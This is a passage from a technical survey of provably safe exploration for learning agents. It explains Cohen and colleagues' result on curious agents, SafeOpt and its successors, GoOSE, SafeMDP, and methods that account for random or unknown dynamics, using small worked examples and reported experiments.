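Information gain does better. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm, and inspecting resolves one of them immediately, so with discounting or a finite horizon the agent inspects. Over an infinite life without discounting, all policies tie at two bits, because waiting eventually reveals any alarm that rings. Viteri and colleagues proved that when the number of possible worlds is finite and each has some prior probability, a strictly better explorer always has higher total information gain. Rewards that look very similar don't have this property.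 In an example with four hidden bits, two rewards based on how far beliefs move are higher for learning three of the bits one at a time than for learning all four at once.

This is a stronger objection to the easily computed drives in practical agents than to BayesExp and Inq, which use information gain. The examples are tiny and built for the purpose, and the results describe policies that maximise each reward exactly, so they don't show how often a trained agent would make such mistakes. The paper also shows that irreversible choices can make complete knowledge impossible. In one example, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unobservable, so no policy can learn both, however much risk it accepts.

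### The Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent could maximise expected reward under its current beliefs instead of aiming for asymptotic optimality, exploring only when it expects that to increase its reward. The idealised agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives some prior probability to every computable environment. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

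Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a small example. A safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown starting time and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "forever", 1/4 to a starting time of zero, and steadily less to later times. With γ = 0.9, never trying the second action is worth 0.5. Trying it once, at the first step, gives

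0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875.

The action already works with probability 0.25, in which case the agent collects a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise, the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action. Trying once is better than never trying, so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early.

Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never work is then 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

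(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. An agent that has explored this late stops for good, even though it may be giving up a reward of 1 forever. An asymptotically optimal agent couldn't leave that possibility untested.

The agent in the example risks only a lost reward, but adding danger shows that a Bayes-optimal agent isn't necessarily safe. Suppose the first attempt also had a 10% chance of destroying the agent and ending all reward. Trying would still be worth 0.9 × 0.5875 ≈ 0.53, so the agent would take the risk. It would decline only if the chance of destruction were above about 15%.

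How much an agent explores also depends on its prior. In the discussion under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post on the theorem, a reader asked why Cohen and his colleagues didn't recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so Bayes-optimality alone is a poor guide to how much an agent will explore. He thought a Bayes-optimal agent would strike a less bad balance between learning and safety, though not necessarily the right one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can fix AIXI's failure to become optimal. By Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the added exploration would also bring back the danger of irreversible harm.

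### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem sets no limit on how long an agent can survive before it is destroyed. The agent with a 50% chance of surviving 10³⁰ steps is still certain to be destroyed in the limit. A designer who needs a robot to last ten years therefore cannot use the theorem to predict whether it will.

No one can build the agents the theorem describes, either. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal across all computable environments, and the 2019 paper on Inq shows that no computable random policy is strongly optimal across them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) comes closest, with a variant of BayesExp that a program can approximate ever more closely, though the program can't determine when the approximation is close enough. The theorem shows that no designer can guarantee both optimal behaviour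 in every computable environment and lasting safety from an accessible disaster. It doesn't predict the deaths of the curious game-players in the previous section, because they had no guarantee of optimality.

"Incapacitated" also covers agents that have lost little or no ability. If the robot's owner puts a gate across the stairs, that fall becomes inaccessible, but the robot is hardly worse off. The term also covers an agent that gets better and better at protecting itself, so that its greatest chance of self-destruction in any situation falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but argue that it does suit an advanced agent in the real world that can't. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen is a means of self-harm. That is plausible for an agent that has lost all access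 to dangerous objects, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from one that has become good at protecting itself.

The proof's most important limit is the range of environments it covers. It depends on imaginary worlds in which the 51st attempt brings endless reward. Another reader of the forum post objected that nobody needs to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. Cohen answered that we are only "pretty sure" they won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Both points are fair. The proof works for any smaller class of environments that still includes these imaginary worlds, but fails once a designer can justify excluding them. Safe-set methods exclude them by assuming that similar actions have similar results.

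In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studied an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act. He proved that if every input the agent meets is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to find out which inputs it would benefit from acting on, and its average loss compared with the best policy can't shrink to zero.

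## Proofs that a set of safe options can be extended step by step

Plaut's result concerns an agent for which everything is unfamiliar. An agent is much better off if it starts out knowing one safe option and how quickly safety can change between similar options. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this knowledge in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They proved that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe option and still finds the best option it could have reached safely.

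### How SafeOpt certifies an option

The agent chooses from a finite list of options, such as the settings of a machine, and each trial returns a noisy reading of an unknown function f. In the original version, the agent wants to maximise f and also has to keep it above the safety threshold h. One of the paper's examples is a film service that looks for films a user will love without ever recommending one the user will strongly dislike. Trying one option doesn't change the effect of the next, so the agent can't get stranded.

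People must supply a *seed set* of options they already know to be safe. A Gaussian process then gives every option a confidence interval based on the readings so far. After each new reading, the agent keeps only the part of each option's new interval that overlaps the old one, so lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise.

The agent also needs the *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance between options. A safe option x certifies another option x′ if

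lower bound(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The left-hand side is the lowest value f could have at x′, given the lower bound at x. If f is at least 1.2 at one setting and can fall by at most 1 per unit, it is at least 0.2 one unit away. The safe set contains every option that has passed this test. Because the lower bounds never fall, no option leaves the set.

Most options in the safe set aren't worth measuring again. SafeOpt considers only two groups. An *expander* is a safe option that would certify something new if its true value turned out to be at its upper bound, which means that

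upper bound(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

for some x′ outside the safe set. A *potential maximiser* is a safe option whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set, so it may still be the best one. The agent measures whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest confidence interval.

The agent therefore uses the pessimistic bound alone to decide whether an option is safe, and uses optimism only to choose which safe option to measure next.

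### Six options in a row

In a small example of the rule, six options, numbered 0 to 5, lie one unit apart and have true safety values of 1.4, 2.3, 1.7, 0.75, −0.2 and 0.8. The threshold is 0, so only option 4 is unsafe. L is 1, which is correct because neighbouring values never differ by more than 1. The seed is option 0. For simplicity, each reading equals the true value and gives bounds of ±0.2.

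| Option measured | Bounds | Distance within which it certifies others | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 2.1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.5 | none |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 | none |

After these four measurements, no expanders remain. Option 3 is one unit away from option 4 and would need an upper bound of at least 1 to certify it, but its upper bound is 0.95. Option 2 is two units away from option 4 and would need an upper bound of at least 2, but its upper bound is 1.9. Option 1 is the only potential maximiser, so the agent settles on it and never tries option 4 or reaches option 5, although option 5 is safe.

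More precise measurements wouldn't help. Even if the agent knew the first four values exactly, the best guarantee it could derive for option 4 would be 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

By contrast, an agent that always measures the option it is most uncertain about would go straight from option 0 to option 5, the farthest away, if the kernel falls off with distance. It would eventually try option 4 too, because measuring the other options never removes all the uncertainty about option 4.

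The guarantee depends heavily on L. If the designer wrongly sets it to 0.5, measuring option 0 certifies options 1 and 2, and measuring option 1 certifies all the rest. For option 4 the calculation is 2.1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.6, so an unsafe option easily passes the test. The agent's data don't reveal the error either, because its bounds allow true values of 1.6 for option 0 and 2.1 for option 1, which differ by exactly the 0.5 that the wrong L permits.

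Setting L too high is safe but can stop the agent from learning anything. With L at 1.5, option 0 would need a value of at least 1.5 to certify its neighbour. Its true value is 1.4, so the agent would never leave the seed.

### Why a limited supply of information is enough

The theorem assumes that the seed options are safe, that L is correct, that the noise is bounded and that f has an RKHS norm below a known limit. Sui and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every option the agent tries is safe and that, from some finite round t* onwards, the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best safely reachable one. The designer chooses the accuracy ε.

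With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds hold for every option in every round of the run. A longer run therefore carries no extra risk, whereas it does for the agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

Safety follows almost immediately from the bounds. Proving that the agent makes progress is harder, since it might keep measuring the same few options without ever certifying a new one. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the proof in detail for a version of SafeOpt that allows several safety constraints, separate from the quantity the agent maximises. The proof relies on a limit on the total information gain. This limit, usually written γₙ, is the most that any n measurements could reveal about f.

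The agent learns a lot from its first few measurements. It learns less from later ones because they fall close to earlier ones, so the model can largely predict them. For example, with six unrelated options of prior variance 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the largest possible gain is about 13.8 nats from six measurements and about 27.6 nats, only twice as much, from 600.

The proof combines this limit with the agent's habit of measuring the widest interval. Consider a stage in which the safe set doesn't grow. The bounds only tighten, so expanders and potential maximisers can drop out during the stage but none can join, and the widest remaining interval can't be wider than any interval the agent measured earlier in the stage. The square of an interval's width is also at most a constant times the information that the agent gains by measuring there. If the stage has lasted n rounds, these facts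 together give

n × (current width)² ≤ sum of all squared widths ≤ C × β × γ,

where C depends only on the noise and β is the factor that sets how wide the confidence bounds are. Dividing by n gives

current width ≤ √(C × β × γ / n).

For a finite list of options, γ grows only logarithmically, and β grows slowly enough that the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. After enough rounds, the agent therefore knows every expander to within ε. Then either it can certify a new option and start a new stage, or it has already certified everything that can be certified with that accuracy. There can't be more stages than reachable options, so the process ends.

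SafeOpt uses confidence bounds, not the limit on information, to keep the agent safe. The limit guarantees that the agent finishes, but such a limit couldn't keep the curious agent Inq safe.

The theorem is much less useful for predicting how long learning will take. For the six options, with ε = 0.4 and a 10% failure probability, the formula for t* gives almost five trillion measurements. The tighter confidence bounds that Berkenkamp and colleagues use would reduce this to about 85,000. The example needed only four because it simply assumed bounds of ±0.2, whereas the proof has to cover the worst function its assumptions allow.

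### Safe islands

The theorem compares the agent with the best *safely reachable* option, which may be much worse than the best safe option. To define what is reachable, Sui and colleagues imagine an agent that can learn f to within ε at any option it has certified. Starting from the seed set, they add every x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies

f(x) − ε − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

They repeat this until no new option qualifies. In the example with ε = 0.4, option 1 qualifies from the seed, option 2 from option 1, and option 3 from option 2, and then the process stops. The best reachable option is option 1, with a value of 2.3.

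Option 5 is a safe island, meaning a safe option separated from the seed by an unsafe one. As long as the agent relies only on L, no choice of safe measurements could prove that option 5 is safe. A different function could have the same values at options 0 to 3 but −0.25 at option 4 and −1.25 at option 5, and still never change by more than 1 per unit. Both functions fit all the data the agent can safely collect, but option 5 is unsafe under the second.

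The loss can be large. If the row continued, options 6 and 7 could have values of 1.8 and 2.8 without breaking the limit on L. The agent would never learn that option 7 is better than anything it can reach. Sukhija, Turchetta, Lindner and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same problem with two separate safe regions, where SafeOpt can't find the best overall policy if it starts in the wrong region.

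To reach an island, the agent needs outside knowledge. Someone could test option 5 by other means and add it to the seed set, or a designer could give the agent a model that gives more information about f than L does. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies an option when the Gaussian process's own lower bound for it is above the threshold, and note that in practice one can drop L entirely. If the kernel links distant options, for example because f repeats at regular intervals, this variant could certify an option on the far side of an unsafe gap. The agent would then be relying on the kernel to be right about an option it cannot safely approach step by step.

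An asymptotically optimal agent, like those in the previous section, would have to test options 4 and 5. SafeOpt gives up that kind of optimality, so it can't reach some good options.

### Why the safe set needs its own explorer

Sui and colleagues tested whether it is enough to confine an ordinary optimiser to the safe set. They used GP-UCB, the optimiser that Srinivas and colleagues studied, which always picks the option with the highest upper bound. They compared three agents: SafeOpt, unrestricted GP-UCB, and "Safe-UCB", which follows the GP-UCB rule but only among certified options. The functions were 100 random draws from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 different safe starting points for each.

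GP-UCB found the highest values but sampled some unsafe points. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely did, and of the two, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because its selection rule gave no priority to mediocre options at the edge of the safe set, even when measuring one would have led to a better option.

The researchers also tested the algorithms on recorded film ratings from a public dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films, counting a film as unsafe if its rating was below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score, SafeOpt next recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below it. Across users, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB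 made unsafe recommendations very rarely. The proof doesn't rule out these errors because film ratings needn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

These comparisons show that an agent inside a safe set needs a reason to explore that is separate from its task. But SafeOpt's criterion for exploring is fairly crude. It measures the expander whose value is most uncertain, even if the result is unlikely to settle whether any other option is safe. It also tries to expand the safe set in every direction, even where the new options would not help with the task. Two later methods each address one of these weaknesses.

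### Measuring what says most about safety

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, change what the agent wants to know. Instead of seeking information about the value of f, their agent seeks information about a yes-or-no question: is option z safe? If p is the probability that z is unsafe under the current model, the agent's uncertainty about the answer is the entropy

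H(z) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is largest, at about 0.69 nats, when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It is only about 0.01 nats when the prediction for z is three standard deviations from the threshold, on either side. The value of measuring a safe option x is the amount by which the agent expects this uncertainty to fall:

gain(x, z) = H(z) now − average H(z) after measuring x.

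The agent searches over all pairs of x and z for the largest gain. It may only measure x if x is in the safe set, but z can be any option. The agent therefore looks for the safe measurement that would most reduce its uncertainty about whether some option z is safe.

The average over possible readings has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation,

H(z) ≈ log 2 × exp(−μ(z)² / (π log 2 × v(z))),

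where μ(z) and v(z) are the predicted value and variance at z, and the threshold is 0. If the prediction is half a standard deviation from the threshold, the exact and approximate entropies are both 0.618 nats. With the approximation, the agent can calculate the gain directly.

The new criterion corrects a defect of plain information gain, which does not depend on the readings. Suppose that x has a variance of 0.25, the noise variance is 0.01, and the values at x and z have a correlation of 0.8. If z is as likely to be safe as unsafe, measuring x provides about 0.25 nats of information about whether z is safe. If the prediction for z is already two standard deviations above the threshold, the same measurement provides about 0.05 nats. The plain information gain is 1.63 nats in both cases. An agent that follows the new criterion therefore concentrates on options near the edge of the safe set,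 without needing a Lipschitz constant to locate that edge.

By the usual argument, the agent stays safe with high probability if its confidence bounds are valid, because it only measures options whose lower bound is above the threshold. The exploration guarantee that Bottero and colleagues proved in 2022 is weaker than SafeOpt's. It states that if the safe set stops growing, the variance at every option inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. The agent therefore can't leave part of the safe set poorly measured forever when measuring it better would allow the set to expand. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the safe set will become.

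The theorem's guarantee may also take extremely long to apply. The agent has little reason to measure an option far above the threshold, because the option is plainly safe and measuring it would resolve almost no uncertainty. With predictions of up to 2 and a target variance of 0.04, the theorem's formula requires more than 10²⁰ measurements. This matters less than it seems, since an agent interested in safety gains little by measuring such options precisely.

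A longer paper, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026), closed the gap in the theory. It defines the largest reachable safe set without using L. The definition starts from the seed and considers every Gaussian process whose confidence bounds contain the true values and whose uncertainty on the current safe set is at most ε. An option joins the set if the agent would certify it under all of these models, and this step repeats until no more options join. For a finite list of options, the paper proves that the agent certifies the whole set after a finite number of measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ.

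This result is close to SafeOpt's but uses a different benchmark. Someone who knows f and L can work out SafeOpt's reachable set with simple arithmetic, as in the six-option example. The new set depends on how a family of models would generalise, so its size is much harder to predict.

The longer paper also gives the agent an objective to optimize. At each step the agent calculates how much it could learn about the safety of other options and about the best achievable value, and it makes whichever measurement offers more. Both quantities are in nats, so the agent can compare them directly, although Bottero and colleagues note that the comparison works best if the objective and the safety function have a similar scale. For a slightly simplified version of the rule, they proved that the agent also learns the value of the best reachable option to any desired accuracy.

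### How much the sharper criterion helps

In their main comparison, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 random safety functions of two variables and gave each method 100 measurements. The main competing method was StageOpt, which *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* introduced in 2018 as a successor to SafeOpt. StageOpt first expands the safe set as far as possible, then looks for the best option in it. The 2018 paper reports that StageOpt converges faster than SafeOpt on a broad class of safety functions.

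The new criterion certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant the researchers tried. However, it did only about as well as a simple heuristic that Berkenkamp and colleagues had used, which treats an option as an expander if a reading at its upper bound would enlarge the safe set according to the Gaussian process. Much of the advantage over StageOpt therefore seems to come from removing the Lipschitz constant.

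A second test shows the problems a wrong L can cause. The safety function was e⁻ˣ + 0.05, which is large on the left and falls towards 0.05 on the right, always above the safety threshold of 0. When L was too small, StageOpt treated almost every option as an expander and wasted measurements on the left, where everything was obviously safe. When L was too large, it found no expanders on the right and stopped too early. In these experiments StageOpt used only the Gaussian process to determine which options were safe, so a wrong L only slowed the agent down. In the original SafeOpt, a wrong L can also make the agent try something unsafe.

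The new criterion helped most clearly when some regions were noisier than others. SafeOpt and StageOpt compare the widths of confidence intervals and ignore how noisy the next reading will be. The new criterion accounts for this noise, because a noisy reading gives less information about whether other options are safe. On functions of nine and ten variables with two levels of noise, it found better safe options within the same number of measurements.

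The longer paper again found that an optimiser confined to the safe set can perform poorly. On 50 random functions where the objective was also the safety function, an information-seeking optimiser confined this way did about as well as the new method. When the objective and the safety function were unrelated, it did very poorly, because the edge of the safe set was no longer a promising place to look for good values. The new method and SafeOpt performed similarly in both cases, and neither was noticeably less safe than the other. The same optimiser without restrictions tried unsafe options hundreds of times as often.

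None of the methods in these experiments used bounds that satisfy the theorem. Bottero and colleagues set the bounds at two standard deviations because, they explain, the RKHS norm in the theoretical formula is hard to estimate. An option that only just qualifies as safe then has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe even if the model is right, and the guarantee applies to each measurement separately, not to the whole run. The practice is common, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a safety problem in its own right.

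SafeOpt is also hard to use with many variables because it needs a finite list of options. A grid with 50 values per variable has 2,500 points for two variables but more than 300 million for five. Bottero and colleagues describe methods of this type as hard to apply beyond three variables. Their own criterion works on continuous variables, and they ran it directly on five. For nine and ten, they searched along one randomly chosen line at a time. Even in these experiments, the agent chose at most ten numbers at a time, and the proof that the criterion certifies everything reachable still applies only to finite lists.

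### Learning about safety only on demand

Both methods so far try to certify as many options as they can. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes SafeOpt's expansion as ["undirected"](S2), which is fair because SafeOpt takes measurements along the whole edge of the safe set.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, developed a goal-directed alternative called GoOSE, short for Goal Oriented Safe Exploration.

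GoOSE is an add-on to an existing algorithm, which the paper calls the *oracle*, that suggests options without accounting for safety. If a suggested option is in the safe set, the agent tries it. If not, GoOSE measures safe options that could reveal whether the suggestion is safe, until it can certify the suggestion or rule it out.

To rule options out, GoOSE keeps a second, optimistic set alongside the safe set. An option x′ belongs to it if some x already in it satisfies

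upper bound(x) − L × distance(x, x′) − ε ≥ h.

The optimistic set contains every point the agent might still certify as safe if f turned out as well as the data allow. When a suggestion drops out of this set, GoOSE removes it from the oracle's list and queries the oracle for another. *Transductive Active Learning* explains that the optimistic set shows when the agent can stop trying to certify a point.

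When a suggestion needs checking, a priority function ranks the uncertified options by how useful they would be as stepping stones towards it. The ranking can, for example, be based on the length of the shortest path to the suggestion through the optimistic set. GoOSE picks the highest-ranked option that it could still certify by measuring a safe one. It then measures the most uncertain of the safe options that could certify that pick. If every option has the same priority, the method goes back to expanding in all directions.

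In the six-option example, suppose the oracle requests option 2 for a separate task. GoOSE measures options 0 and 1, which certifies option 2, and lets the oracle use it. It measures the safety of option 3 only if the oracle requests something that depends on it. If the oracle requests option 5 instead, GoOSE has to measure options 0 to 3 before it can conclude that option 5 is out of reach.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE never visits an unsafe option, regardless of the oracle's suggestions or GoOSE's priority function. The number of safety measurements has an upper limit of the same form as SafeOpt's, so in the worst case GoOSE has to explore everything reachable. They also proved that a deterministic oracle ends up making the same suggestions as if it had been given a suitable safe set from the beginning. An oracle that is guaranteed to find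 the best option in a known set therefore keeps that guarantee, but a limited number of extra measurements may be needed.

This separation is attractive for more general agents because the proof doesn't require the oracle to be simple or well-behaved. A curious agent could be the oracle, and GoOSE would block its dangerous suggestions. The savings would be smaller, though, since an agent that seeks information about everything will eventually suggest every option. However sophisticated the oracle is, GoOSE still needs a measurable safety quantity and a reliable way to tell how similar two options are.

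In the first experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used GP-UCB as the oracle and compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions of one and two variables. GoOSE approached the best reachable value faster. The difference was larger with two variables, where the safe set has a longer boundary and more of it is irrelevant to the task.

They then tested route-finding on simulated maps of Mars, where a rover has to reach a goal without crossing slopes that are too steep. The rover can climb slopes of 30 degrees, and the researchers set the limit at 25. Across 64 scenarios from 16 sites, to find a first safe path, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as an earlier algorithm that explores without regard to the goal, while SEO, another algorithm that takes the goal into account, needed 38%.

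SEO travelled much less than GoOSE while exploring. Its total travel was 0.7% of the earlier algorithm's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE, because SEO is designed to keep travel short while GoOSE is designed to save measurements. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also take travel into account by giving distant locations lower priority. However, SEO took far longer to compute each step, and it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path where one exists. GoOSE is guaranteed to eventually find the shortest path within the region it can safely learn about.

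## Proofs for agents that move through an unknown environment

SafeOpt can measure any option in its safe set straight after any other. A rover has to drive to each place it measures, and proving that the destination is safe doesn't prove that the drive is. The only route might cross unsafe ground, or the rover might arrive safely and be unable to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel compare getting stuck to skiing down into a valley that has no lift.

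They therefore define safety for policies instead of states. A policy is safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with at least the probability the designer has chosen. Labelling states as safe or unsafe isn't enough, because the danger can depend on how many times the agent passes through a state.

An agent needs a single return plan that works in every environment it might be in, not just a way back in each one. Suppose a valley has two exits, one of which ends at a cliff, and the agent doesn't know which. There is a way out in either case, but no single return plan works in both. Averaging over the uncertainty can also mislead the agent. Suppose a door is either always locked or always open, with equal probability. In an averaged model, each push opens the door half the time, so the agent would expect to get out after a few tries, even though repeated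 pushes will never open the door if it is locked.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their definition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They use a stricter condition that a computer can check, but the agent still has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) reduced the work by checking whether a place is safe separately from whether the agent can travel there and back.

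### A ledge with no way back

The SafeMDP algorithm works in an environment with finitely many states. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of states, actions and their results.) Each action has a fixed result in each state, which the agent knows in advance. The agent doesn't know the *safety feature*, a number for each state that must not fall below a threshold h, but it can take noisy readings of this number in the states it visits.

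As with SafeOpt, the designer supplies a Gaussian process, a limit on the RKHS norm and a Lipschitz constant L. The agent must also be able to travel between any two states in the seed set without leaving it. A single state is enough if it has an action that keeps the agent there.

A new state joins the set of states the agent may visit only if it passes SafeOpt's certification rule, using the lower bound of a state already in the set. It must also be *reachable*, meaning that one action leads to it from a state in the set. Finally, it must be *returnable*, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from it back to the set, passing only through certified states.

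Suppose a robot can move from its home to the edge of a drop and step down onto a ledge. It can't climb back up, and the only way off the ledge is a ramp that leads home. L is 1 per metre and the threshold is 0. The ledge is one metre from the edge, and the ramp is two metres from both the edge and home. The robot's readings so far give a lower bound of 1.5 at the edge and 1.8 at home.

The ledge is one step away and is certified, since 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. But the best guarantee for the ramp is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so the ledge isn't returnable, and the robot stays off it until it has established that the way back is safe. If more readings at home raise the lower bound there to 2.1, the ramp is certified with 0.1 to spare and the robot may step down. SafeOpt, which ignores movement, could measure the ledge straight away.

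Returnability rules out every one-way trip, including harmless ones. Without the ramp, the robot could never add the ledge to its safe set, whatever it measured. It also couldn't add a wide, safe plain below the drop, even though it could work there for the rest of its life.

SafeMDP uses SafeOpt's expanders. It selects the expander with the widest confidence interval and sends the agent there by the shortest safe path. That expander may be on the far side of the explored area, so the agent can travel a long way between readings.

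Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also proved that after a finite number of measurements it may visit every state that an agent could safely reach and return from if it knew the safety feature to within ε. The agent can't get stranded, because each new state has a certified route back to the previous set, whose states have routes back to the set before it, and so on down to the seed set.

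They tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data from an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre cells. Here safety depended on the move instead of the place, so the algorithm treated each move as an extra state. A move was unsafe if it climbed at more than 25 degrees, a rise of about 47 centimetres per cell. Since the limit applied only to climbing, the rover could drive into a crater in one corner but not out of it, as with the ledge.

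In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the returnability test soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety threshold crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version without expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

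The comparison covers only one area, and the researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration. They also fixed β, the factor that sets the width of the confidence bounds, at 2. For a 10% failure probability, the theorem's formula makes β more than 29,000 times the information limit γ by the tenth round. Even if γ were one nat, the bounds would lie 171 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. The simulation is good evidence that an explorer needs the returnability test, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

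### When actions have random results

A rover on sand or ice doesn't always reach the spot it was steered toward. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) proved that an agent can preserve its ability to return even when its actions have random outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) combines a safe return with the goal-directed search of GoOSE, the add-on that checks another algorithm's suggestions.

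The agent knows the probability of each result of each action and always observes its own state exactly, but it does not know the safety function. It must be able to stay inside its seed region whatever the random results of its actions.

To find the returnable states, the agent starts with all the certified states. It keeps a state if some action there has a chance of bringing it closer to the current safe set and no chance of taking it outside the certified states. It then repeats the test using only the states that remain, because a slip from one of them might land it in a state it has just removed. When the test removes no more states, every remaining state has a way back to the safe set on which no slip can take the agent outside the certified states.

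Some chance of getting home on each attempt is enough, because the agent can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the chance that the agent is still out after 50 attempts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and it tends to zero as the number of attempts grows. The same arithmetic made disaster certain in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but here it makes the return certain because the agent has already ruled out the actions that could end in disaster.

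Suppose the ramp below the ledge is icy. The ledge passes the test if a slip leaves the robot on the ledge, because it can try again. The ledge fails if a slip can send the robot over a cliff, even one time in a million. A robot that aims for one cell may land in a neighbouring one instead, so every cell where it could land has to pass.

The agent carries out this procedure twice, first using worst-case estimates of the danger to compute a pessimistic safe set, which limits where it may go, and then using best-case estimates to compute an optimistic one. It then uses the two sets as GoOSE does, to choose safe measurements that could show that a route to its goal is safe.

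The way the agent builds the sets guarantees that it stays among safe states and can always get back, provided the confidence bounds hold and the transition probabilities are right. Shinde and colleagues offer no counterpart to SafeMDP's proof that the agent eventually explores everything it safely could.

Tests of the method used eight simulated landscapes with hidden hazards. The agent moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise veered diagonally to one side or the other. It reached its goal without a violation in all 80 trials. A version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness reached the goal in 35% of trials and committed a violation in the other 65%. With no violations in 80 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the method's true violation rate still extends to nearly 4%.

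If movement errors follow a bell curve, even huge errors have some probability, so a designer can't demand zero chance of leaving the safe set. For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues therefore estimate the danger across the places where the agent is likely to land, and they drop the return requirement. Over 425 runs, the agent reached its goal in 70% and committed a violation in 6.8%, while the version that ignores randomness reached its goal in 42% and committed a violation in 50%. They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

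In a variant, whenever the agent had nowhere left to explore that it could certify as safe, it relaxed the safety test by narrowing its confidence bounds by 1%. It reached the goal in 88% of runs, but violations rose to 9.9%.

### When the agent doesn't know what its controls do

Both methods assume that the agent knows how its actions move it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025; listed by NeurIPS as *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*) reverses what is known and what is unknown. Its agent knows the limits it must respect, such as the positions of obstacles and a maximum speed, but not its *dynamics*, meaning how its position and speed respond to its controls. This makes it hard to gather data, because the agent can't steer precisely to an informative state until it has learned its dynamics.

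A Gaussian process models the dynamics, which must be Lipschitz continuous and have a known bound on their RKHS norm. The noise must also be bounded. The designer provides a safe region. Under every dynamics model consistent with the data, the agent must be able to stay in this region and travel between any two points in it within a limited time. For the simulated drone, the region consists of states with near-zero speed.

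A plan is pessimistically safe if it respects the limits and ends in the safe region under every model consistent with the data. The agent looks for a pessimistically safe plan that would pass through a poorly understood state under at least one of these models.

Suppose each unit of command moves a cart c metres, and the agent knows only that c is between 0.5 and 1.5. There is a drop three metres from the starting point, and the first metre is the safe region. A command of 1.9 from the starting point takes the cart between 0.95 and 2.85 metres, so it is safe for every possible c. The agent can also bring the cart back to the safe region. If its next command is two-thirds of the distance the cart has travelled, in the opposite direction, the cart ends up within 0.72 metres of the starting point whatever c is.

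The agent may have been aiming for 2.85 metres. If the cart stops at 1.9, the agent has missed that target but learned that c is 1, so it can now safely use any command below 3.

The proof generalises this. If the agent already knew the dynamics to within ε along the whole route, and the noise never exceeded η, the plan and the outcome could differ after h steps by at most

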